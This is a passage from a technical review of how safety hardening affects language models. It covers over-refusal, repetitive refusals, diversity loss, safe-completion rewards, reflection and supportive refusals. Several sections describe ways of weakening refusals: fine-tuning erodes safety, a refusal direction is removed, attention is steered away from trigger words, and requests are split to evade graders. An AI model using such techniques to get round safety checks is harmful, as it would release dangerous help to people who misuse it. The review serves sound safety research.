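- **Compare the share of remaining failures that the hardening fixed**, as well as the rise in points. The crime edit fixed about 85% of the crime prompts that the original model hadn't refused and about 92% of the sexual ones, so its smaller rise on crime doesn't mean that it worked less well there.
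- **Test at several strengths or thresholds.** Near the point where a model refuses everything, a change that is specific to its category and one that isn't look the same.
- **Read a sample of the new refusals.** A model that gives safety reasons for refusing a language lesson has probably learned them from another category, and a refusal rate alone wouldn't show where the refusal came from.

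## What happens to the variety of answers

Anyone who reads a sample of a hardened model's refusals may notice that many of them begin with the same words. Researchers call this a loss of diversity, but they use the same name for two other changes, and evidence for one of the three says little about the others:

- Refusals come to sound alike. The model turns down a request to forge a passport and a request to stalk someone with the same sentence.
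- Harmless answers come to resemble one another. Asked ten times for a story about a lighthouse, the model writes much the same story ten times.
- The range of viewpoints narrows. Asked ten times whether a city should ban cars from its centre, the model takes the same position every time.

Only the research on refusals tests safety training directly. Most studies of harmless answers and viewpoints compare a model before and after all of post-training, which is everything a developer does once the model has learned to predict text, including training it to be helpful.

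### Refusals that open with the same words

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the first five words of the responses. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of the responses to harmless instructions but over 20% of those to harmful ones. Llama was more repetitive than Qwen, and half of its responses to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

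Zhang and colleagues also compared whole responses using self-BLEU. BLEU is a score that reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each response against the model's other responses and averages the results. The average is 1 if all the responses are identical and close to 0 if they share almost no phrases. They count responses as collapsed above 0.5, a value they chose because it separates harmless answers from refusals in the models they studied. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so ten refusals that gave the same reason in different words would count as varied.

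Developers want some of this repetition. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on variation in model outputs, sorts tasks by whether variety helps or hurts. Creative writing needs variety, but a model's safety decisions should be uniform, because it should decline a dangerous request however someone phrases it. The model can still word those refusals in many different ways. Varied wording matters because repetitive refusals seem to go with mistaken refusals, as Kim and Kim found, and possibly with safety training that wears off sooner.

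### Learning a refusal like any other sentence

Zhang and colleagues tested what a model learns from a stock refusal. In three runs, they trained on harmful and harmless instructions together and changed only the responses to the harmful ones. Every harmful prompt got the same refusal in the first run and the same fluent but unrelated sentence in the second. In the third, each harmful prompt got a safe response written for it. They then measured how closely the model reproduced the target response on training prompts and new ones.

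The model reproduced the fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on new prompts, and learned the unrelated sentence just as quickly. It matched the tailored responses much less closely, but no model could predict the exact wording of a response to a prompt it hadn't seen. The comparison between the two fixed sentences is more informative. Once the model recognises a prompt as harmful, it can recite a refusal without using anything else in the request.

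The researchers also looked at the gradient, which is the change to the weights that a training example calls for. They calculated it for the same four harmful prompts with different target responses:

| Target response | Loss | Size of the gradient | Cosine similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
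| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Response written for the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The loss is higher when the model was less likely to write the response anyway. The fixed refusal required a change about eight times as large as the tailored response did. Adding one standard explanation to every refusal removed only part of this difference. The calculation uses only four prompts and covers only the model's output layer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate the effects of length, variety and relevance to the prompt.

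### Varied refusals and how long safety lasts

Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning makes models more willing to fulfil harmful requests, so a developer who hardens a model and then keeps training it may lose the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the style of the safe responses affects this loss. They trained three models that had no earlier chat training on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones with safe responses, and then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. The safe responses were either stock refusals or explanations of why the particular request was harmful. These are the shares of harmful test prompts that got a harmful answer, averaged over three seeds:

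| Model | Stock refusals, after safety training | Stock refusals, after further training | Explanations, after safety training | Explanations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations were safer at both points, but it is less clear whether they also kept their safety better. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose by 26 points with explanations and 38 with stock refusals, but Mistral's rose by about 60 points with either, and Qwen's rose slightly more with explanations. In a separate test, further training on school maths cut Llama's refusals of harmful prompts from 60.6% to 16.2% when it had been trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% when it had been trained on explanations. This is better evidence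 that explanations make safety more durable, although even the model trained on them ended up refusing only about a third of the harmful prompts.

The explanations did not reduce over-refusal. The Llama model refused 9.6% of the safe questions in XSTest after training on explanations and 9.2% after training on stock refusals. Kim and Kim had halved mistaken refusals with a similar change, but their models had many more refusals to remove, because safety examples made up a fifth of their training data, compared with a tenth here, and they counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

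The explanations may also have a small drawback. The Llama model trained on them gave fewer harmful answers overall, but 5.2% of its responses to 520 harmful prompts contained quite specific harmful detail, compared with 4.0% after training on stock refusals, a difference of about six responses.

Explanations differ from stock refusals in length and content as well as variety. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied the refusals in smaller steps. They paired the same harmful prompts with four kinds of safe response, from least to most varied:

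1. The same one-sentence refusal for every prompt.
2. One of ten stock refusals, chosen at random.
3. A safe response that another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote for the prompt.
4. The same safe responses, rewritten in ten styles such as witty, poetic or technical.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, again with three seeds. The more varied sets produced safer models. They then trained the models further, either on harmful answers or on ordinary instructions, and the models first trained on less varied sets lost their safety faster, even when they started from the same level of safety. Comparing sets 1 and 2 mainly shows the effect of wording, because their refusals are equally short and equally unrelated to the request. Sets 3 and 4 have roughly the same content.

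Huang and colleagues also offer a theory for this. Let S be the chance that the model responds safely to a harmful prompt, aᵢ the chance that a safe response starts with word i, and bᵢ the same chance for an unsafe response. In the simplest version, which treats every possible word as independent of the others, the model's resistance to its current training is

rebound = −S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²,

where a negative value pushes the model away from safety. The sum Σaᵢ² is the chance that two safe responses start with the same word. Suppose that S is 0.9 and that unsafe responses start in many ways, so that Σbᵢ² is 0.1. If every safe response starts with the same word, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If ten first words are equally likely, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.08. Further training on ordinary instructions does little to counter this push, because they contain nothing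 about harmful requests.

Huang and colleagues say only that their experiments are consistent with the theory, because they couldn't measure these forces in a real model. They also trained and tested on the same harmful prompts, so their results show how long the model keeps declining requests it has already seen. Their safety score counts only safe responses to harmful prompts, so a model could score well by refusing everything.

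*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) acknowledges this last weakness and another in its control experiment. Its refusal runs used 1 and 154 distinct responses as targets, while the run with ordinary answers used 1,000, so the comparison can't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of repetition. The paper suggests generating a different refusal for every prompt or mixing in ordinary harmless examples.

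### Harmless answers before and after post-training

Claims that safety training makes harmless answers more alike are common, but the experiments behind them mostly tested something broader. Dhingra writes that researchers widely attribute homogenisation, the convergence of outputs, to post-training "driven by safety objectives", and cites three studies from 2024 and 2025:

- Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's outputs less varied, both for one prompt and across prompts. Their evidence includes summaries of texts, a task with no obvious connection to safety.
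- Padmakumar and He compared essays that people wrote with the help of a post-trained model and essays that people wrote with a base model, meaning one without post-training. The essays written with the post-trained model were more alike.
- Moon and colleagues compared essays by models with essays by people. Each additional essay added less variety when a model had written it, but this comparison doesn't involve a model without safety training.

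None of these comparisons, as Dhingra describes them, changes the safety training and leaves everything else alone.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that post-training reduces diversity, citing studies in which post-trained models had less varied concepts and language than base models and did worse at randomness and open-ended creativity. In the paper's own, narrower experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man when asked for a love story about a nurse. This shows a strong default, but the experiment had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training caused the default, let alone whether safety training did.

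Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. To compare answers by meaning, they turned each one into a list of numbers with a separate language model and averaged the distances between all pairs. A distance of 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated. These are the average changes, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

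| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages, and both kept about a third of the original diversity but lost the rest at different points. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training data. Think's supervised data came from only two other models, whereas Instruct's came from several sources. Instruct started from Think's supervised version, and the broader data restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore any of it.

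They also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers a sample contains. It is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where each λᵢ is the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction of meaning. Sixteen identical answers score 1, two groups of eight identical answers score 2, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16. Post-training cut the average from about 3.4 to 1.8.

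Measures of wording can miss a loss of variety in meaning. On a set of story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An automatic judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on this task, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

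A drop in diversity can also come from losing wrong answers, which does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring diversity over all the answers and then over only the correct ones. Among the correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following explicit instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

The Olmo experiment is good evidence that post-training as a whole reduces the variety of harmless answers, and that data from a few sources reduces it early. But the experiment compares kinds of post-training data without isolating the safety examples, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a few thousand refusals would cause.

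### Viewpoints, and a test that removes safety training

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. That figure is based on how similar the answers were in meaning, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check for contradictions between pairs of answers. Think's answers still tended to contradict each other, while Instruct's didn't, which suggests that Instruct had narrowed in the positions it took as well as in how it expressed them. But the researchers couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of opinion or incoherence.

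Dhingra cites a more specific way that safety can narrow a model's output. Mire and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models gave lower scores to text in African American English. A chat model trained on those scores would probably use and accept that dialect less, though its opinions wouldn't necessarily change.

The only experiment here that removes safety training and measures the result comes from survey research. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used data on about 600 respondents to a Taiwanese election survey. Three open models received each person's background and answers to 28 questions, then predicted the person's answers to 14 others. The researchers repeated the test on versions of the models with the refusal direction removed. The variance ratio is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones, so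 a value below 1 means the simulated people were too alike.

| Model | Variance ratio, original | Variance ratio, refusal direction removed | Exact predictions, original | Exact predictions, refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (120 billion weights) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma3 (27 billion) | 0.67 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 45.4% |

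Removing safety training widened the range of opinions in only one of the three models, gpt-oss, so safety training doesn't seem to narrow the range in general. Accuracy in gpt-oss also fell by 6 points, so part of the extra spread may be errors. In Gemma3 the simulated people became much more alike. A random forest, a statistical model with no safety training, had a variance ratio of 0.72, lower than the ratios of two of the three original language models. Predicting people from limited information seems to narrow the range of answers by itself.

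Scores also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The original gpt-oss scored 0.32 on a question about strong leaders and 1.24 on one about independence from or unification with China, where its predictions were more spread out than the real answers.

This is only indirect evidence about hardening. Removing a direction from a finished model is different from never training it to refuse, and it affects refusal in general rather than one harm category. The prompts also described how the whole population had answered, which gave the models a target for how varied their predictions should be. And the test measures differences between simulated people, whereas a user who asks for advice cares about the range of answers to one question.

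### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured the variety of a model's harmless answers before and after hardening it against one category of harm. Zhang and colleagues came closest, by scoring the models' harmless answers on their similarity to reference answers. The scores hardly depended on which kind of safe response they used in training, but fell gradually as they raised the share of safety examples from 10% to 80%. These scores don't measure variety, because ten answers to one prompt could become nearly identical while staying just as close to the reference.

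This paragraph is therefore inference. A few hundred refusals about malware probably have little direct effect on how a model writes stories. The harmless data that developers add to limit over-refusal could matter more, because it consists of the kind of answers the model gives to everyone. The Olmo results suggest that variety could shrink if thousands of these answers come from one source, as when Gupta and colleagues trained a model on its own sampled answers. A guardrail classifier doesn't change the model, so it avoids this risk for every answer it lets through, but a fallback model might give more or less varied answers than the original.

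### Measuring the change without counting refusals as variety

A simple way to measure variety is to sample several answers to each harmless prompt and compare the average distance between them before and after hardening. This comparison can be badly misleading if the hardened model sometimes refuses some of those prompts.

Suppose that two real answers to a prompt are 0.6 apart on average, an answer and a refusal 0.9, and two refusals 0.1. These distances are invented. If the model refuses a share r of the time, the average distance between two random responses is

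0.6(1 − r)² + 0.9 × 2r(1 − r) + 0.1r².

The terms are for two answers, one answer and one refusal, and two refusals.

| Share of responses that are refusals | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.63 |
| 35% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

Raising refusals from 5% to 35% makes the model look more varied, although users get fewer answers and those answers differ from one another no more than before. The variety score peaks at about 27% refusals and doesn't fall below its starting value of 0.60 until refusals pass 55%.

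The pooled score can also hide a real loss of variety. If hardening raised refusals from 5% to 35% and cut the average distance between real answers from 0.6 to 0.5, the pooled average would stay at 0.63.

Scoring answers and refusals separately solves this, much as Karouzos and colleagues separated correct answers from wrong ones. For each prompt, a developer would report the share of refusals, the average distance between answers and the average distance between refusals. The distances between answers should cover only prompts that both the original and the hardened model answered at least twice. Otherwise, only the hardened model's average would leave out the prompts it now refuses, which may be the ones that used to get the most varied answers.

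Some distortion remains even then. A hardened model may refuse where it once gave more daring answers and keep the tame ones, so the surviving answers look more alike even if the model hasn't changed how it writes them. The user loses the same variety either way, but in this case reducing refusals would bring the missing answers back. One way to check is to list the distinct ideas or positions in the original model's answers and count how many the hardened model still offers. This count would also show whether the range of viewpoints has narrowed, which distances alone can't establish.

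The prompts should include unrelated open-ended requests as well as ones close to the hardened category, such as a request for a crime story if the model was hardened against violence. The Olmo stories show why the developer needs to measure meaning as well as wording. As with the refusal tests, the developer needs a control copy trained on ordinary data and several seeds for each copy.

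## Changing what the model is rewarded for instead of refusing more

Matched training data and better-worded refusals help a model decide which requests to refuse, but it still has to either answer or refuse. That choice works badly for dual-use requests, because a general answer may be harmless while a detailed one could help someone do serious damage. An alternative is to grade the answer itself and reward the model for being as useful as it can without giving dangerous detail.

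OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way and calls the method safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two wordings of a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, the other like a demand for instructions. OpenAI's o3, which learned to either answer or refuse, answered the engineering version in full, with component values, and refused the other in one sentence. GPT-5 withheld the values even from the engineering version, but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

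A licensed fireworks technician would probably have preferred o3's answer. In this example, grading the answer made the model safer but less helpful to a legitimate user. Any gain in helpfulness must come from requests that o3 would have refused.

### Scoring an answer for helpfulness and safety

Safe-completion training has two stages. For the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers) each prompt together with the safety policy for the prompt's harm category. The model responds with a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompts, so the new model has to learn to apply the policy without being given it.

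The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores how helpful an answer is, h, and another scores how well it follows the policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A serious violation gets s = 0, a mild one something in between, and a fully compliant answer s = 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting useful alternatives. These invented scores show how the product ranks different answers to a dual-use request:

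| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Training that rewards only the correct choice between answering and refusing would give both refusals the same score. Multiplying the safety score by the helpfulness score gives the more useful refusal a higher reward, which encourages the model to keep helping after it declines part of a request.

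The product rules out serious violations, but the last row shows that an answer with a mild violation can still score higher than the best safe answer if it is sufficiently more helpful. This makes the formula a little looser than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is helpfulness within strict policy limits.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to fit the method. The decision to refuse now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting, rather than on whether the prompt seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The model can therefore give a broad overview of well-known methods when a user asks how car thieves work. It should still refuse anyone who states a plan to cause harm, even if the information they want would otherwise be allowed.

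### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in safety training, one model learning to refuse and the other learning safe completions. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. All four answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent, judged each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. These are the changes from refusal training to safe completions:

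| Intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 | Helpfulness, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method. It shows a real safety gain on dual-use prompts, where judgements about intent are least reliable. The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. A bare refusal scores 1 on the scale, a refusal with safety information scores 2 and one with concrete alternatives scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by adding these to its refusals.

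The benign row matters most for over-refusal, and the controlled gain there is small. Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness on these prompts but no refusal rate, so their results don't show how many mistaken refusals the method removes.

The researchers also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, combining the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. Safe-completion models' unsafe answers were less harmful for all three kinds of intent. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. On these prompts, the controlled safe-completion model matched its refusal-trained counterpart on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

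The controlled model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild, as the product formula would lead one to expect. Whether that is a good trade depends on the category, since a few more mild violations matter less in answers about shoplifting than in answers about pathogens.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote which:

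| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons in each pair were ties. Answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

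Training a model to reason before answering gives it a chance to consider harmless explanations for a suspicious request, and it reduces over-refusal somewhat. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this doesn't fix the cause, because the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models and scored the reasoning and the final answer for harm. The reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of the request, and when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. The prompts were plainly harmful, so the test is only indirect evidence for their argument about ambiguous requests.

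Their remedy is to train the model to think through the harmful reading and then still answer safely. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns a reward for being harmful, up to a cap, and the answer earns one for being safe:

reasoning reward = min(harm score of the reasoning, 0.3), answer reward = 1 − harm score of the answer.

On harmless prompts the model earns a reward for a helpful answer, which discourages it from refusing everything.

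Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. A response with harmless reasoning and a harmless answer earns 0 + 1 = 1. A response that scores 0.3 for harm in both parts earns 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so the total is the same for a safe refusal and a partly harmful answer. The model's reasoning became more and more harmful, even on ordinary requests, and its answers to those requests got worse. When Kim and Kumar skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the harmful reasoning faded away.

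The version that worked applies each reward only to its own part of the response. The slightly harmful answer then gets a reward of 0.7 and the safe one gets 1, regardless of how their reasoning scored. Kim and Kumar call the resulting model SEAR. It is very small, with 1.5 billion weights.

They measured how often each model withstood two automated attacks and how often it answered harmless look-alikes from three test sets, then combined the two rates into one score:

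| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR (separate rewards) | 0.930 |
| Same data, rewards added together | 0.910 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger model trained to reason about safety | 0.909 |
| Same data, reward for the answer only | 0.892 |

The score is the quadratic mean of the two rates, √((a² + b²)/2), which measures balance poorly. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, and a score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both rates or 99% on one and 87% on the other. The comparison still supports separate rewards, because three of the four models share the same training data and starting point, but a gain of 0.02 on one small model is modest.

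SEAR also resisted an attack aimed at its reasoning slightly better than the other versions did. Its answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 0.894 for the version with added rewards and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model of similar size. The scores come from the same moderation tool that supplied the training rewards, which may inflate the scores of all the models trained with it.

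The method also produces harmful text by design. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the model works through a blackmail scheme in its reasoning and then refuses to help. If a developer shows users the reasoning, or it leaks, people could read the harmful content left out of the answer.

### Asking the model to reflect before it refuses

Reflection can also reduce needless refusals without any change to the rewards. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted five chat models from Google and Meta to reason about each request before answering it. Compliance with XSTest's safe questions rose in all five, by 6 to 16 percentage points. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 86% to 94%. With or without the prompt, none of the models complied with more than 2% of the unsafe questions.

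Si and colleagues then trained this habit into 15 models that had no earlier chat training, with between 2 billion and 70 billion weights. The training set had only 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. The safe answer to each harmful request was a reflection on why it was harmful, followed by a standard refusal. Ordinary instructions got no reflection, so the models don't take longer to answer everyday questions.

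The largest reported gain was for Llama-2-70B, which answered 64% of safe XSTest questions after ordinary safety training and 96% after training with reflections written by GPT-4. Reflections that each model wrote for itself helped less and seemed to weaken safety slightly. With them, four models complied with MaliciousInstruct requests 1 to 3 percentage points more often than after ordinary safety training. With GPT-4's reflections, compliance changed by between -4 and +2 points.

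These results fit Kim and Kim's finding that moving a refusal statement to the end of the answer reduces mistaken refusals. In both cases the model has to write about the particular request before it reaches the stock phrase.

### Changing the request at the time of use

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads. A different group, Yuan and colleagues of *Beyond Over-Refusal*, looked for the words that trigger refusals using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. It picked out the trigger words that people had marked with an accuracy of 0.82. They then tried three ways to weaken those words:

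- Another model rewords the request without the triggers.
- An added instruction tells the model to ignore the trigger word.
- Attention steering reduces the weight that the model gives to the word as it processes the prompt.

They tested these on four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The figures below are averages over the four, as percentages of prompts that the models complied with:

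| Method | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 50.3 |
| Rewording | 97.7 | 53.3 |
| Ignore-word instruction | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Attention steering | 95.7 | 61.0 |

Rewording had the best ratio, raising compliance with safe prompts by 7.5 points and with unsafe ones by about 3. The ignore-word instruction raised compliance with safe prompts only slightly more than with unsafe ones, and attention steering raised compliance with unsafe prompts about twice as much as with safe ones. For Llama-2-13B, steering raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 28.5% to 44.0%. Compliance with unsafe prompts rose for every model under every method, although the paper's abstract describes safety protections as robust.

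This is hard to avoid, because the same word often makes a harmless prompt look dangerous and identifies a harmful one. A rewording tool that runs on every request will reword the harmful ones too. A developer could limit it to requests that the model has refused and a separate check considers harmless, but then the check has to make the distinction that the model couldn't.

The starting compliance rate of about 50% on unsafe prompts is oddly high, since Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused nearly all the unsafe questions in XSTest, which this test set extends. The gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups judged compliance, so the changes in the table are more informative than the rates themselves.

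### Refusing well when refusing is right

Some requests should get a refusal however the developer trains the model, but a refusal can also include safer help, and Li and colleagues found that some already do. In *AltSteer*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to make such refusals more common without retraining, by steering the model's activations in two directions. One is a refusal direction. The other is the difference between activations for refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative, and activations for one-sentence refusals.

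The method steers only when the model's activations on a prompt already lean towards refusal. It then changes the mix as the answer proceeds. At word position i of a maximum T, the strengths are

refusal: a(1 − √(i/T)), alternative: b(1 + √(i/T)).

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two strengths start at a = 1.5 and b = 1.0. They reach 0.75 and 1.5 a quarter of the way through the answer, and would reach 0 and 2.0 if it ran to full length. The model therefore declines first and then suggests something else.

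Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama-3.1's responses that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, while its compliance with safe XSTest questions stayed at 93.6%. But some of the alternatives contained harmful content, and the share that did rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model also offered alternatives about three times as often, the share of all responses with harmful alternatives rose from about 2% to about 13%, which is a serious increase for a category such as biological weapons.

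Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing from the method. It already gave safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, and steering changed this to 83.1% while raising the share of harmful alternatives from 6.1% to 8.0%. The method seems worth considering only for models that refuse curtly, and only where a leaked detail would do limited damage.

In categories such as self-harm, a curt refusal can fail someone who needs help. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) draws on crisis counselling and related methods to design refusals for five categories: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. Each response consists of a kind but clear refusal, a short calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a supportive closing. The paper tests this design on Qwen3.5-27B with a long system prompt and, separately, by fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples.

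An automatic judge scored answers to 500 new prompts on whether the model refused, used a recognised psychological approach, referred the user to outside help and responded to the particular request. The system prompt raised the average score to 92.0 out of 100, from 71.9 with a generic prompt. Referrals rose from 64.8% to 95.2% of answers. Part of this gain just reflects the model following its instructions, since the prompt asks for the same things the judge scores. The judge agreed only moderately well with two human raters, and the study didn't test whether the answers help anyone in distress.

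The prompt that made refusals kinder also made the model more cautious elsewhere. On XSTest, refusals of unsafe questions rose from 63.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe questions nearly doubled, from 12.4% to 24.0%.

Without a system prompt, the fine-tuned model complied with none of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, but it refused only 17.0% of XSTest's unsafe questions, down from 59.0% before fine-tuning. Barmina and colleagues think the new behaviour didn't carry over to questions unlike the training data. Or the XSTest judge may not have recognised some of the supportive responses as refusals. That would also help explain why the model seemed to refuse just 3.6% of safe questions, even though the researchers saw it treat some harmless prompts as crises.

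The fine-tuned model's answers were also less relevant to the request, probably because Barmina and colleagues built the whole training set from 14 handwritten responses. A model can repeat a compassionate template without using the rest of the prompt, as with the stock refusals that Zhang and colleagues studied. For someone in distress, a reply that doesn't address their situation may be little better than a stock apology.

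### Matching the remedy to the symptom

A developer whose hardened model refuses too much should first send the same prompts with any guardrail classifier switched off, to find out which part of the system is refusing. Where to start then depends on the pattern of refusals. If the model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the best starting point is usually training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) select examples from the region between harmless and harmful prompts in a model's activations, because wrongly refused prompts often lie there.

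| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes refused | The model has linked refusal to words or framing that harmful and harmless prompts share | Helpful answers to closely matched harmless prompts, or reflection before refusing | Harmful requests answered, especially disguised ones |
| A whole topic refused | A classifier with a wide safety margin, or safety data with no answered questions on the topic | A rewritten classifier policy, or answered questions from the topic in training | Harmful requests on that topic that now get through |
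| Dual-use help withheld | A policy that judges the request and ignores how much detail the answer needs | Safe completions for general help, verified access for professionals who need the detail | How severe the remaining unsafe answers are |
| Curt refusals | One stock refusal as the training target | Refusals with reasons and safe alternatives, and supportive ones for self-harm | Harmful detail in the alternatives, and replies that ignore the request |

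These remedies don't substitute for one another. Safe completions don't help a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, because the method is meant to withhold it. Nor does verified access help a student who asks how a historical poison worked and gets a one-line refusal. The table omits rewording requests at the time of use because that is a stopgap for people who can't change the model.

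### Objections to grading the answer

Grading answers makes training depend heavily on the grader's accuracy. Automatic judges do badly on specialised advice and on responses to deliberate attacks, and reinforcement learning can magnify their mistakes. If the safety grader wrongly gives s = 1 to a kind of dangerous answer that is also very helpful, that answer earns the highest possible reward, and training will steer the model towards it. Under refusal training, a grader only has to detect whether the model refused, which is much easier. The human reviewers in OpenAI's study offer some protection against grader mistakes, but Yuan and colleagues chose them for their record on knowledge work, and it may take a specialist to spot dangerous detail in a biology answer.

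A user could also ask for several general answers, each acceptable alone, and combine them into something the policy would forbid. OpenAI's graders could miss this because they score the final response in a conversation. A flat refusal would give that user nothing to combine, but refusal training doesn't prevent the problem either, since o3 gave the whole answer to a prompt that merely sounded technical. Yuan and colleagues report no test of what a determined user could assemble over many requests.

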